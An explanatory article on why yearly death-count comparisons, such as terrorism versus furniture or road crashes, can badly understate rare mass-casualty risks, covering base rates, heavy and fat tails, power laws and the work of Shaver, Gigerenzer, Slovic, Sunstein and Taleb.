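# When comparing deaths per year misleads about rare catastrophes

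## What does a comparison of deaths per year claim?

A comparison of deaths per year ranks dangers by how many people each kills in an average year. Journalists, engineers and officials use such rankings to argue that people fear the wrong things, worrying about terrorists or reactor accidents while tobacco, cars and falls kill far more of them. The comparison is nearly always between a common killer, meaning a cause of death that takes many lives every year in separate small events, and a threat that kills few people or none in most years but occasionally kills a great many at once. People have long disagreed about whether one average can fairly represent both. The dispute bears on how governments divide money between public health, counterterrorism and pandemic preparedness, and lately on how seriously they take the risks of AI.

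### The furniture argument

Andrew Shaver, then a doctoral candidate in public policy at Princeton, made a much-repeated version of the argument in the Washington Post in November 2015, ten days after terrorists killed about 130 people in Paris. His article is now on the site Good Authority as *You're more likely to be fatally crushed by furniture* (2015). His main claim was that since the attacks of 11 September 2001, Americans had been no more likely to be killed by terrorists than by falling televisions and furniture. He added that about 100 Americans die in vehicle accidents every day, and that on the day of the Paris attacks cancer killed roughly three times as many French people as the terrorists did. He also wrote that the US government had committed trillions of dollars to the war on terror but spent very little by comparison on vehicle safety and on research into Alzheimer's disease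 and diabetes.

With its unstated parts filled in, the argument runs like this:

1. Since September 2001, terrorists have killed no more Americans per year than furniture has, and far fewer than cars, diabetes or Alzheimer's disease have.
2. What each cause killed per year in that period is about what it will kill per year from now on.
3. A danger is important in proportion to the deaths to be expected from it.
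4. Public money should go where the importance is.
5. The government spends far more on terrorism than on the larger killers.
6. So it should move money from terrorism to the larger killers.

The counts of deaths and dollars are matters of record, but the conclusion drawn from them depends on three inferences, each of which can fail on its own: from past deaths to expected deaths, from expected deaths to importance, and from importance to where effort should go. Past deaths are a poor forecast when the record is too short to contain the worst events, or when the danger is changing. Expected deaths are a poor measure of importance when many deaths at once do harm that the same number spread over decades would not. The extreme case is ruin, a loss such as human extinction from which there is no recovery. Importance is a poor guide to spending when the next dollar saves more lives on a small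 problem than on a big one, which may happen if the big problem already has plenty of money or nobody knows how to reduce it.

Shaver acknowledged that whether moving the money would save more American lives "depends on the respective marginal benefits", meaning what the next dollar would achieve in each place. He also accepted that some, perhaps most, of the counterterrorism budget was warranted. These concessions matter more than their place near the end of the article suggests, because they mean that death counts alone cannot settle budgets. Yet Shaver opens the article by advising readers who want to prevent American deaths to consider asking Congress for diabetes and Alzheimer's research.

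The same figures also serve a more modest purpose, which is to reassure readers. Someone who only wants to know whether to be personally afraid needs only a forecast, since a given person's chance of dying is roughly the expected deaths divided by the population. Much of the article uses the figures this way, and its argument is stronger there.

Shaver argues that people disagree with the ranking because they overrate hazards that they cannot control, that they dread, or that can harm many people at once. Some of the evidence for this is strong. In one study people wrongly guessed that tornadoes and floods killed about as many Americans a year as asthma and diabetes, when diabetes alone killed tens of thousands and tornadoes fewer than 1,000. Such mistakes do harm. Shaver cites a calculation by the risk researcher Gerd Gigerenzer that the extra driving after September 2001, by Americans avoiding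 planes, killed more people than had died aboard the four hijacked aircraft. But calling fear of mass-casualty events a bias assumes that the yearly average captures everything worth fearing. If a hazard that can kill thousands in a morning is worse than its average suggests, extra fear of it is at least partly correct.

### Earlier comparisons

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, made a systematic comparison of this kind in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, published in the journal Science. He calculated deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as driving, flying and hunting, and compared them with estimates of the benefit in dollars. He concluded that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them than when others impose them. Ten years later, *Analyzing the Daily Risks of Life*, by the Harvard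 physicist Richard Wilson, gave the method its most popular form. It listed things that each raise a person's chance of death by one in a million, including smoking 1.4 cigarettes, travelling 10 miles by bicycle or 300 by car, and living within five miles of a nuclear reactor for 50 years, counting only accidents. The bicycle figure is based on counted deaths, but the reactor figure had to be calculated because no American power reactor had ever had an accident that killed people living nearby.

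The best-known calculation of that sort is the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. A team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology traced chains of equipment failure that could end in a melted core and multiplied the probabilities along each chain. The executive summary compared the results with everyday hazards. It put an American's yearly chance of death at about 1 in 4,000 from motor vehicles, 1 in 10,000 from falls, and 1 in 5 billion from accidents at 100 reactors. The reactor figure covered early deaths and left out the cancers that radiation would cause years later. In 1978 a review group appointed by the Commission and led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the general method but found that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its probabilities. The group could not say whether the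 probabilities were too high or too low, so the summary had ranked a well-measured figure for cars against a reactor figure whose error was unknown. The group also judged the summary a poor description of the full report and open to misuse. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979, two months before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

### Averages, expectations and tails

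Much of the confusion comes from using "deaths per year" for two different quantities. The first is the recorded average, which is the number of deaths in some past period divided by its length in years. A related figure is the base rate, which is how often something has happened in the past, used as a guide to how often it will happen. A river that has flooded a town 4 times in 100 years has a base rate of 4 per cent a year, and if those floods drowned 12 people, the recorded average is 0.12 deaths a year.

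A recorded average depends on where the counting starts. This was the main point of Scott Alexander's 2016 reply to Shaver on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He used the example of the earthquake in Haiti on 12 January 2010, which by his figure killed about 100,000 people. A count from 13 January to the date of his post gives almost no earthquake deaths a year, while a count from 11 January gives about 15,000 (he rounds up to 20,000). Shaver's count began just after the worst terrorist attack in American history, and by Alexander's arithmetic, starting two days earlier raises the average from between 5 and 10 deaths a year to about 200. Alexander thought neither starting date was fair and had no neat solution. He suggested using a fixed block, such as the last fifty years, but admitted that any block is arbitrary. One of his readers proposed an average that gives each earlier year a little less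 weight, then pointed out that this only replaces the choice of a starting date with the choice of how quickly the weights fall.

The other quantity is expected deaths, the sum of each possible death toll multiplied by its probability. If the risk does not change, this is the true long-run average per year. It can differ greatly from the recorded average. Giant asteroids have a recorded average of zero because none has killed a human. But if one strikes about every ten million years and would kill about a billion people today, as Alexander supposes, expected deaths are 1,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 100 a year.

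Suppose a stretch of road kills 9, 10 or 11 people a year, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. A dam above a nearby town has a 1 per cent chance each year of collapsing and killing 1,000 people. Expected deaths are 10 a year for each. After fifty years, the road's recorded average will be very close to 10. The dam's will be 0 with a probability of about 60 per cent, 20 with a probability of about 31 per cent, and 40 or more otherwise. It cannot be 10, because a single collapse brings it to 20. Someone who compares the two records will most likely conclude that the dam is harmless.

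The list of possible tolls with their probabilities is called a distribution. The road and the dam have the same average but very different distributions. The usual measure of this difference is variance, the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean, which is 0.5 for the road and 9,900 for the dam. Variance alone doesn't show how bad the worst outcomes can get. The dam's variance is huge, but the dam cannot kill more than 1,000 people.

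The tail of a distribution holds its largest outcomes. In a thin-tailed risk, the probabilities of larger outcomes shrink so fast that no single event can dominate the total. If a town averages 10 fatal accidents a year, each killing one person and none making another more likely, then a year with 20 or more deaths happens about once in 290 years, and a year with 30 or more about once in 4 million. Furniture accidents are also thin-tailed, and Alexander jokingly made the point that nobody needs to fear one that kills millions.

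A risk is heavy-tailed if the probability of more extreme outcomes falls more slowly than any exponential. In an exponential decline, every additional 10 deaths cuts the probability by the same factor. If every 10 deaths halves the probability, an event with 100 more deaths is about a thousand times less likely. Under a heavy tail, the probability eventually falls more slowly than that, whatever the factor, and a few events can account for most of the total deaths.

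The extreme kind is the fat tail, where the chance of exceeding a given size falls as a power of that size. Suppose that events killing at least 10 people happen once a year on average, those killing at least 100 once a decade, those killing at least 1,000 once a century, and so on. Events that kill between 10 and 100 people then add about 23 deaths to the long-run yearly average. Events that kill between 1,000 and 10,000 add the same number, although most people will see few or none of them in their lifetimes. The power, here 1, is called the tail exponent and written α. A smaller exponent means a fatter tail.

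### What the common killers take each year

The Global Burden of Disease study, led by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington, provides the most detailed figures for common causes of death, with estimates for 204 countries and territories. Its newest tobacco estimate appears in *Morbidity and mortality attributable to tobacco exposure* (2025), a conference abstract. Nobody can count tobacco deaths one by one, because death certificates record heart disease or lung cancer, so the researchers estimate what share of deaths from each disease would not have happened without exposure to tobacco. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026) gives a similar total of more than 7 million deaths a year, including over 1.6 million among non-smokers exposed to second-hand smoke. WHO takes this total from the Global Burden of Disease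 study, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

For road crashes, WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026) gives a toll for 2025 without a range of uncertainty. On the same day, van der Lubbe, Moberg and colleagues (2026) published a higher estimate for 2023 in *Global, regional, and national burden of road injuries 1990–2023*, based on death registers, clinical records and police reports. The WHO figure is well inside the range around that estimate. For falls, the newest estimate with a range is in *Global, regional, and national burden of falls from 1990 to 2021*, which, like the road study, draws on the Global Burden of Disease study. An older figure of 684,000 deaths a year still appears, for instance in The George Institute's *New WHO report to bolster global action*, and is at the very bottom of the newer range.

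| Cause | Deaths worldwide | Year | Range of uncertainty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 7.36 million | 2023 | 6.37–8.30 million | *Morbidity and mortality attributable to tobacco exposure* |
| Road crashes | 1.16 million | 2025 | none given | WHO |
| Road crashes | 1.34 million | 2023 | 1.04–1.58 million | van der Lubbe and colleagues |
| Falls | 0.80 million | 2021 | 0.68–0.87 million | *Global, regional, and national burden of falls from 1990 to 2021* |

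None of these ranges extends more than about a quarter above or below its central figure. They describe how precisely researchers know the number of people who died in a given year, not how many could die in another year. The distinction hardly matters for common causes of death, because their tolls change slowly. Even the near doubling of deaths from falls between 1990 and 2021 was a rise of only a little over 2 per cent a year. The distinction matters a great deal for the dam above the town, because an official could know for certain that it has caused no deaths and still be wrong about the danger.

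## When are deaths per year a sound guide?

An official could safely trust the road's record, unlike the dam's. Fifty years of counted deaths give a good estimate of next year's toll, and a comparison of deaths per year is a good way to rank dangers of that kind. It works under these conditions:

- The deaths come from many separate events.
- No single event can kill more than a small share of the yearly total.
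- The rate is stable, meaning that the chance of an event and the spread of sizes change little over time.
- The record is long beside the usual gap between large events.
- The deaths have little shared cause that could suddenly bring many of them together.

Tobacco deaths have an obvious shared cause, but smoking kills over decades, so the toll cannot rise suddenly.

The number of events in a record, rather than the number of deaths, determines how informative it is. If events are independent and about equally deadly, the typical relative error in a recorded average is one divided by the square root of the number of events. Suppose two causes each kill 30 people a year on average, one of them singly and the other in accidents that kill 150 people about every five years. A ten-year record will contain about 300 single deaths and 2 accidents. The typical error is about 6 per cent for the single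 deaths and 70 per cent for the accidents. The error for the accidents is larger if they also vary in size.

### Road deaths

About 40,000 people die on American roads in a typical recent year. If the deaths were independent and the danger never changed, the total would vary only by chance. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far it typically is from the average, would be the square root of 40,000, which is 200 deaths, or 0.5 per cent. The total would fall between 39,800 and 40,200 in about two years out of three, and would reach 41,000 about once in 3.5 million years.

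Actual road death totals vary much more than they would by chance alone. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) counted 32,744 deaths in 2014 and 43,230 in 2021. Its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 36,640. Over those years the total rose or fell by an average of about 5 per cent a year, compared with the roughly 0.6 per cent expected from chance.

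A small part of the difference comes from crashes that kill several people. Most of it comes from causes that affect all drivers together, such as the weather, the economy and driving speeds. In 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, conditions changed for everyone at once, so deaths could rise without one crash causing another. Americans drove about a tenth fewer miles, but deaths per mile rose by about a fifth and total deaths by 7.3 per cent.

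A hundredfold jump in US road deaths would mean 4 million deaths in a year, more than one American in a hundred. No single crash could contribute much to that total, so it would take millions of fatal crashes. If driving did become a hundred times deadlier, most people would stop driving within days. Causes that affect many crashes at once have never changed the toll nearly that much. In records going back to 1975, the largest rise in any quarter over the same quarter a year earlier was 21.7 per cent. Someone who forecast each year's deaths from 2015 to 2025 by repeating the previous year's figure would never have missed by as much as 11 per cent of that figure.

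### Falls from ladders

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risks, strongly criticizes comparisons between epidemics and household accidents. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), he warns against comparing fat-tailed processes that multiply, such as epidemics, with thin-tailed ones, particularly those with Chernoff bounds. Under such a bound, the probability of a total far above the average shrinks exponentially as the total grows. His mathematics also explains why household accidents are so predictable.

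A Chernoff bound is an upper limit on the probability that the total of independent yes-or-no outcomes will be far above its average. Deaths from ladder falls fit this description, because each person either dies in a fall this year or doesn't, and one person's fall doesn't make anyone else's more likely. For the toll to double, many extra people must have the same rare accident in the same year. The chance of all these independent accidents happening is the product of their separate small chances, which is extremely small. The bound therefore falls exponentially as the expected number of deaths grows.

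If m deaths are expected, the chance of at least twice that many is at most (e/4)ᵐ, or about 0.68ᵐ. With 10 expected deaths, the chance of 20 or more is at most 1 in 48 (the actual chance is about 1 in 290). With 100 expected deaths, the chance of 200 or more is below 1 in 10¹⁶.

These numbers depend on knowing the rate. Someone who took the 2020 road toll as the expected figure for 2021 would have put the chance of a toll as high as the actual one below 1 in 10⁹⁵. The bound rules out a catastrophe caused by chance alone, but ruling out a change that raises everyone's risk at once requires knowing how large such changes can be.

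Independence also distinguishes deaths from ladder falls from deaths from plague. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, class car accidents, heart attacks and falls from ladders as thin-tailed, and note that Chernoff bounds apply to thin-tailed counts but not to fat-tailed ones. Like a fatal fall, death from plague is a yes-or-no outcome for each person, but an infected person raises the risk for everyone nearby, so the individual probabilities can't simply be multiplied.

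### Driving instead of flying

The comparison is most useful when fear pushes people from a safer choice to a more dangerous one. The best-known evidence that this happens comes from Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, whose figure Shaver cited. His first study, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), covered the three months after the attacks. His fuller analysis, *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), extended to 18 months.

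Nobody recorded who drove instead of flying, so Gigerenzer looked for signs of this switch in federal statistics. Airline passengers flew 20 per cent fewer miles in October 2001 than a year before, and 12 per cent fewer in December. In the eight months before the attacks, Americans drove 0.9 per cent more than a year earlier. The increase rose to about 3 per cent for the twelve months from October, then fell to 0.5 per cent. The largest increase, 5.2 per cent in the last three months of 2001, was on rural interstate highways, where people make many of their long trips.

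Gigerenzer estimated the extra deaths by taking the average number of fatal crashes for each calendar month from 1996 to 2000 and adding nine, because early 2001 had averaged about nine more a month. All twelve months from October 2001 were above this baseline, by a total of 1,505 fatal crashes. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, this comes to 1,595 extra deaths, about six times the 256 passengers Gigerenzer counts on the four hijacked planes.

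The size of the surplus is weak evidence by itself. It is about 4 per cent of a year's fatal crashes, which is far more than chance would produce but less than the average yearly change in road deaths since 2014. The timing is better evidence, since the surplus came and went with the extra driving after five steady years. But driving grew only about 2 percentage points faster than before the attacks. At ordinary risk per mile, that would explain roughly half of the extra crashes, so either people also drove more dangerously or something else contributed.

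Oliver Kuss raised a related objection to the first study in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, a reply that reuses Gigerenzer's title. Kuss warned of the ecological fallacy, which means inferring what individuals did from totals for a whole population. Without examining individual deaths, nobody can tell whether the victims would otherwise have flown. Gigerenzer accepts that the figure is an estimate and that a non-experimental study cannot rule out every other explanation. Some travellers may also have switched to cars because airport security was slower, rather than out of fear.

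The pattern did not recur in Spain. After bombs on Madrid commuter trains killed about 200 people in March 2004, López-Rousseau repeated the analysis in *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* (2005). Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but road traffic and fatal crashes also fell. Gigerenzer's suggested explanation is that Spaniards depended less on cars, had better public transport and were more used to terrorism. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Cycles of Dread*, no such effect has been discernible after other attacks either. The effect probably did occur in the United States, but 1,595 is a rough figure and there is little reason to expect the same after every attack.

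The advice to keep flying doesn't depend on that figure. Gigerenzer cites an estimate that driving 12 miles is about as dangerous as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles. By that estimate, a 600-mile drive is about fifty times as dangerous as the flight. Even if new hijackings had made flying ten times riskier, the drive would still have been about five times as dangerous. When the gap between two averages is that wide, a large error in one of them doesn't change the choice.

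### Dread and probability neglect

The psychologist Paul Slovic studied why people fear some hazards much more than their death tolls suggest. He and his colleagues asked people to rate many hazards on qualities such as how controllable they are, and found that several ratings tended to rise and fall together. Slovic called the most important cluster "dread risk". A hazard scores high on it if it seems uncontrollable, frightening, deadly and able to kill many people at once, as nuclear power did.

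In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reported that lay people's judgements of risk closely followed dread, while experts' judgements followed yearly deaths. When asked to estimate yearly deaths, lay people gave roughly sensible answers. A table of death counts therefore probably wouldn't change their minds, because many already had a fair idea of the counts and meant something broader by "risk".

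A more definite mistake is to disregard how unlikely a danger is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that people tend to do this when the danger arouses strong emotion. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports two experiments. In one, people who read a vivid description of the cancer that arsenic in drinking water can cause would pay the same amount to remove the risk when the risk was ten times larger. In the other, people asked for the same compensation for a 1 per cent chance of a painful but harmless electric shock as for a certain shock.

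These results show that people hardly respond to probability, but they do not by themselves show that people worry too much. Someone who pays the same to remove a small risk and one ten times larger may be paying too little to remove the larger one. Sunstein's *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003) goes further and claims that people are often far more concerned about terrorism than about statistically larger risks in ordinary life. Deaths per year seem a natural remedy because a recorded average combines how often something happens with how many people it kills, though its reliability depends on the quality of the record.

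Taleb disputes part of the psychological evidence. He points out that the hazards whose death tolls people overestimate in surveys, such as floods, tornadoes and botulism, are mostly heavy-tailed. He suggests that people may be allowing for how severe these events can be. That could justify some of the wrong guesses about tornadoes, but not the answers about electric shocks, because the shock was equally bad at either probability.

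### One person's risk and a country's

For a personal choice, average deaths per year are usually enough. A person either dies or survives, so the probability of death completely describes their risk, and that probability is the same whether or not other people would die on the same day.

A government is responsible for the total number of deaths, which can vary in very different ways even when each resident's risk is the same. Suppose each of a million residents has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, so that expected deaths are 10. If the deaths are independent, the total will nearly always be between 1 and 20. If they all depend on one event, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that all million residents die, and otherwise none do.

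Even a slight correlation between deaths, from causes that residents share, can make the total much more variable. If ρ is the correlation between any two residents' deaths and n is the number of residents, the variance of the total is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if deaths were independent. With a million residents and a correlation of only 0.0001, the variance is about 100 times larger, and the standard deviation rises from about 3 deaths to about 32.

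Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and his colleagues calculated that in 17 of 24 badly hit places, the average daily risk of dying from the virus for people under 65 equalled that of driving between 13 and 101 miles. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) rejected the figures, but their main objection would apply even if the figures were right. Infections multiply in a way that car deaths do not, so a low risk for each person today is a poor guide to how many people in a country may eventually die. Contagion also complicates the personal choice, because anyone who risks infection also puts others at risk.

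Governments can rely on average deaths per year for road safety because the number varies little from year to year. John Mueller and Mark Stewart apply a similar cost-benefit method to counterterrorism, where the number varies much more. This variation matters to a government partly because a society may find many deaths at once harder to absorb than the same number spread over several years.

### Sharks, lightning and airliners

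Shark attacks meet the conditions easily. They nearly always kill one swimmer at a time, and one attack doesn't cause another. Lightning is similar, although a strike can kill several people sheltering together, or more if it ignites a fuel store. Where either cause kills few people, the yearly count varies by a large percentage. A cause that averages 25 deaths a year will typically vary by 5, or 20 per cent. This variation hardly matters when comparing it with a cause that kills thousands.

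Airline crashes are a harder case because they are rare and each can kill hundreds of people. Taleb and colleagues put the American rate at fewer than one fatal crash in 25 million flights. At exactly one in 25 million, a country with 5 million flights a year would average one crash every five years, but about one in seven ten-year periods would have no crashes. A useful average therefore needs data from many countries over several decades. That average also reflects the inspections and training that keep crashes rare, so a low figure doesn't justify cutting either.

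Deaths per year are a sound guide to the risk of accidental plane crashes if the record is long enough, because an aircraft has a limited number of seats and one accident seldom leads to another. They are not a sound guide to the risk of hijackings. On 11 September 2001, one group of attackers seized four airliners on the same morning and killed about 3,000 people, most of whom were not on board.

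## Why can decades of records understate a heavy-tailed risk?

Even a careful count of hijacking deaths before September 2001 would have included no attack that killed thousands, because none had happened. We don't know the true risk of such an attack, so we can't say exactly how far off the count was. For an invented threat, we can calculate the true risk and compare it with what a record would contain.

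The threat kills 100 people in an ordinary year, and every year it has a 1 per cent chance of killing a million. Expected deaths are about 10,100 a year, nearly all of them from the catastrophe. As with the dam described earlier, about 60 per cent of 50-year records (0.99^50) contain no catastrophe. Those records average 100 deaths a year, about a hundredth of the expected figure, while a record with one catastrophe averages about 20,000. Across all possible records the errors cancel out, because the overestimates are rarer but larger on average. But a country has only one record, which is more likely than not to contain no catastrophe and so understate the risk.

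An official might at least question the dam's record, since the dam had killed nobody, but this threat kills people every year, so its record looks informative. If the ordinary deaths are independent, a statistician with 50 years of data and no catastrophe would report an average of 100 deaths a year, give or take about 3. That margin of error is right for ordinary years, but the estimate leaves out catastrophes, which account for 99 per cent of the expected deaths.

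More years of data improve the estimate very slowly. If a catastrophe happens once a century on average, a record must cover about 300 years to have a 95 per cent chance of including even one. Estimating the average to within about 20 per cent takes around 25 catastrophes, or 2,500 years of records, and the danger would have to stay the same throughout.

### Power laws

Real catastrophes come in many sizes. The simplest power law gives the chance that an event kills more than x people as

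P(X > x) = (L/x)^α

where X is the number killed, L is the smallest event counted and α is the tail exponent. If α is 2, events above a given size become four times rarer when the size doubles. If α is 1, they become only twice as rare.

For α above 1, an event kills αL/(α−1) people on average. The average of a nonnegative quantity X is the area under the curve of P(X > x). The curve is flat at 1 up to L, so the area there is L. The area beyond L is L/(α−1), and adding the two gives αL/(α−1). When α is 1 or less, the area beyond L is infinite, so the average is too.

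The same formula gives the share of all deaths that the largest events cause. The deadliest fraction p of events are those larger than L × p^(−1/α). These follow the same power law with this higher minimum, so their average size is p^(−1/α) times the average for all events. Since they make up a fraction p of events, their share of all deaths is p × p^(−1/α) = p^((α−1)/α).

| α | Average toll if L is 10 | Deaths caused by the deadliest 1% of events | Events below the average |
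|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 5% | 70% |
| 2 | 20 | 10% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 30 | 22% | 81% |
| 1.1 | 110 | 66% | 93% |

When α = 1.1, the events that cause two-thirds of the deaths are so rare that a record of a few dozen events probably includes none of them.

The formula also explains why the worst event on record is a poor guide to the next record. Events that exceed the old record follow the same power law, with the old record as their minimum. On average, they are three times as large as the old record at α = 1.5 and eleven times as large at α = 1.1. Taleb gives the example of a planner who builds levees for the worst flood so far. That flood must have exceeded the previous worst, so a planner who had used the same method before it would have built too low.

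### How slowly the average settles

When a risk has a fat tail, most records understate the average deaths per event because they lack the rare, very large events that raise the true average. For a record of 100 events with α = 1.1, on average 63 per cent of the expected deaths come from events larger than any in the record, and a typical record gives an average less than half the true one. With 1,000 events, the share of expected deaths from such larger events is still about half. With 100 events and α = 2, it is only 9 per cent.

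Halving the error in an average takes about four times as much data for risks with a finite variance, which include thin-tailed risks. For power laws with α between 1 and 2, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(1/α − 1), where n is the number of events. Halving it takes about 8 times as much data at α = 1.5 and about 2,000 times as much at α = 1.1.

In *How Much Data Do You Need?*, Taleb (2018) calculated how many observations from a power law give an average as stable as the average of 30 observations from a normal distribution (a bell curve). For a power law with α = 3, it takes 543. For α of about 1.14, where a fifth of events cause roughly four-fifths of the total, it takes more than a billion times as many as for the normal distribution.

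These numbers seem too high by Taleb's own criterion, which compares the average absolute error of the two estimates. At α = 3 the variance is finite, and the ordinary formula for the error of an average shows that 114 observations are enough. At α = 1.14, the growth rate Taleb gives for such sums implies that millions of observations are needed, rather than tens of billions. His conclusion still holds, because no record contains a million catastrophes.

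Taleb recommends estimating α first and then calculating the average from the formula. This uses the data better because every event helps to determine α, whereas the few largest events determine the recorded average. But when α is near 1, a small error in it greatly changes the calculated average. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) give the typical error in α as α divided by the square root of the number of events. With 100 events and an estimate of 1.1, that is 0.11. The average is about 6 times L if the true value is 1.21, but infinite if it is 0.99.

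### Where the counting starts

The average can depend heavily on whether the record includes a single event. Scott Alexander's essay on Slate Star Codex made this point with earthquake deaths in Haiti and terrorism deaths in America, each counted from just before and just after the disaster.

Another of Alexander's examples, influenza, uses too low a figure for ordinary flu. He put ordinary flu at about 20,000 deaths a year worldwide and the 1918 pandemic at 100 million, so a century that includes 1918 would average about a million deaths a year, some fifty times as many as a century that begins just after it. But WHO's *Influenza (seasonal)* (2025) puts seasonal flu at 290,000 to 650,000 deaths a year from respiratory disease alone, at least 14 times Alexander's figure. Estimates were already much higher than his when he wrote. UN News' *Respiratory diseases linked to seasonal flu claim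 thousands of lives every year* gives the previous global estimate as 250,000 to 500,000.

With WHO's range and Alexander's toll for 1918, including the pandemic makes the century's average 2.5 to 4.5 times as high, which is a large increase but far less than fiftyfold. Alexander also supposes that terrorists might kill 3 million people with a nuclear weapon once a century, or 30,000 a year on average, and calls this as bad as an average flu season. By WHO's figures, it is at most about a tenth as bad.

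People often study a danger because a disaster has just happened, which can bias their estimate of the risk. Barlow, Sherlock and Tawn (2019), in *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules*, examined the River Lune in north-west England, which in December 2015 reached the highest flow ever measured on a British river. Based on data up to 2014, the estimated frequency of a flood that size was less than once in 1,000 years. Adding the 2015 data raised it to about once in 200 years. They argue that including the flood that prompted the analysis tends to exaggerate the danger, while leaving it out probably understates it. They propose including the flood but adjusting the calculation to account for its having prompted the study.

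The invented threat shows how large this bias can be. Suppose researchers estimate the yearly chance of catastrophe as soon as the first one happens, by dividing one by the number of years they have been counting. If the true chance is 1 per cent, their estimates will average about 4.7 per cent, because a catastrophe that comes early produces a very high estimate. If they leave that catastrophe out of the count, their estimate will always be zero.

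A count that begins with a record disaster can also make a risk seem to decline when it hasn't. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that violence has declined since 1945. In *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, Taleb tested whether chance could explain such a decline by simulating 100,000 histories that each began with the Second World War and continued with wars drawn at random from an unchanging fat-tailed distribution. The actual decline after 1945 was about 156,000 casualties per conflict, adjusted for population growth. The trend in the simulations varied by about 400,000 either way, so the decline was well within what chance could produce. But that much random variation could easily hide a real decline too, so the test doesn't settle whether war has become less deadly.

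### Testing for a heavy tail

One simple check on the recorded average is to divide the death toll of the largest event so far by the total deaths so far, and repeat this as new events occur. If the true average is finite and the rate is stable, the ratio eventually falls towards zero. If the ratio stays high or keeps jumping back up, a few events dominate the total and the recorded average is unreliable.

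Clauset and colleagues include data on the intensity of 115 wars between 1816 and 1980, measured as battle deaths per 10,000 people in the countries at war. The most intense war accounts for about 21 per cent of the sum of all the intensities. If the intensities followed an exponential distribution, the largest would account for about 5 per cent on average. Taleb did a similar calculation for financial prices, but raised each price change to the fourth power so that large changes counted for more. In 46 years of silver prices, one change made up 94 per cent of the total, compared with less than 1 per cent expected under a normal distribution.

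The check can expose a heavy tail but cannot rule one out. After 50 quiet years of the invented threat, the worst year accounts for only 2 or 3 per cent of all deaths, so the threat looks safe. The first catastrophe raises that share to over 99 per cent. In Joseph Walker's interview *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan*, Taleb explains that a single extreme event can refute a thin-tailed model, but a quiet period is consistent with a fat tail.

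Even when a tail is clearly heavy, its exact shape is hard to determine. The main alternative to the power law is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. A lognormal can look almost the same as a power law over the range of the data, but its tail eventually falls faster and its average is always finite. Clauset and colleagues tested their methods on artificial data. With 100 observations or fewer, they could not rule out a power law even when the data came from a lognormal or an exponential distribution.

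They then examined 24 real data sets that other researchers had suggested might follow power laws. Seventeen were consistent with one, but only word frequencies in English text gave convincing support. They could rule out the lognormal only for the sizes of web downloads. Wars and terrorist attacks could have followed either distribution. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) gives a mathematical reason for the difficulty. The power law is a limiting case of a lognormal cut off at a minimum size, so a test can reject particular lognormals but never the whole family.

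Two distributions can give similar estimates for moderate events but very different ones for the largest events and for average deaths. Take a power law with α = 1 and a minimum of 10 deaths, and a lognormal chosen to resemble it. Under either one, about 10 of every 100 events kill more than 100 people and about one kills more than 1,000, so we couldn't tell them apart from a record of 100 events. But events that kill more than a million people are 13 times rarer under the lognormal. The lognormal's average is about 80 deaths per event, while the power law's is infinite, or about 215 if no event can kill more than 8 billion people.

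Taleb argues that the choice between a lognormal and a power law often makes little practical difference, because a lognormal with a high variance behaves much like a power law. Both make a recorded average unreliable, but the choice does matter for estimating how often to expect a million deaths.

### What a cap on deaths changes

No event can kill more people than are alive, so the average number of deaths must be finite. With α = 1, every tenfold range of sizes adds the same amount to the average. There are about nine such ranges between 10 deaths and 8 billion, so the average is only 215.

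An average can be finite and still be almost impossible to measure. Taleb and Cirillo estimated α for wars at about 0.5 and capped the toll at roughly the world's population. In a simplified version of their model, every war kills at least 10,000 people, and any war that would exceed a cap of 7.2 billion kills everyone. The average war kills about 17 million people. Half of that average comes from the one war in about 850 that kills everyone, and no historical record could show whether such a war is that likely.

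Taleb and Cirillo's full model smooths the approach to the cap, but it also has to extrapolate far beyond any war that has happened. It estimates that the true average is between 3.3 and 3.8 times the recorded average, depending on the smallest war included. For wars with at least 10,000 casualties, the recorded average, adjusted for population growth, is about 9 million, and the estimated true average is about 31 million. This is good evidence that the recorded average could be several times too low, but much weaker evidence for 31 million in particular, because that figure assumes the pattern in past wars continues up to wars that kill nearly everyone.

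### When the average is uncertain but low

A heavy tail makes an average uncertain, but it doesn't by itself make the average large. The tail exponent, α, determines how deaths are divided between small and large events, but the yearly toll also depends on how often events happen and how many people the smallest ones kill. If a hazard causes one fatal event a year, with a minimum of one death, expected deaths are 3 a year when α = 1.5 and 11 a year when α = 1.1, which is a much fatter tail. A recorded average would be a poor estimate in both cases, but the expected deaths are still far fewer than those from road crashes.

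Clauset and colleagues warn that distributions that fit the same data equally well can give enormously different forecasts for rare events such as major earthquakes and meteor impacts. This is a reason to doubt any confident claim that a risk is large or small.

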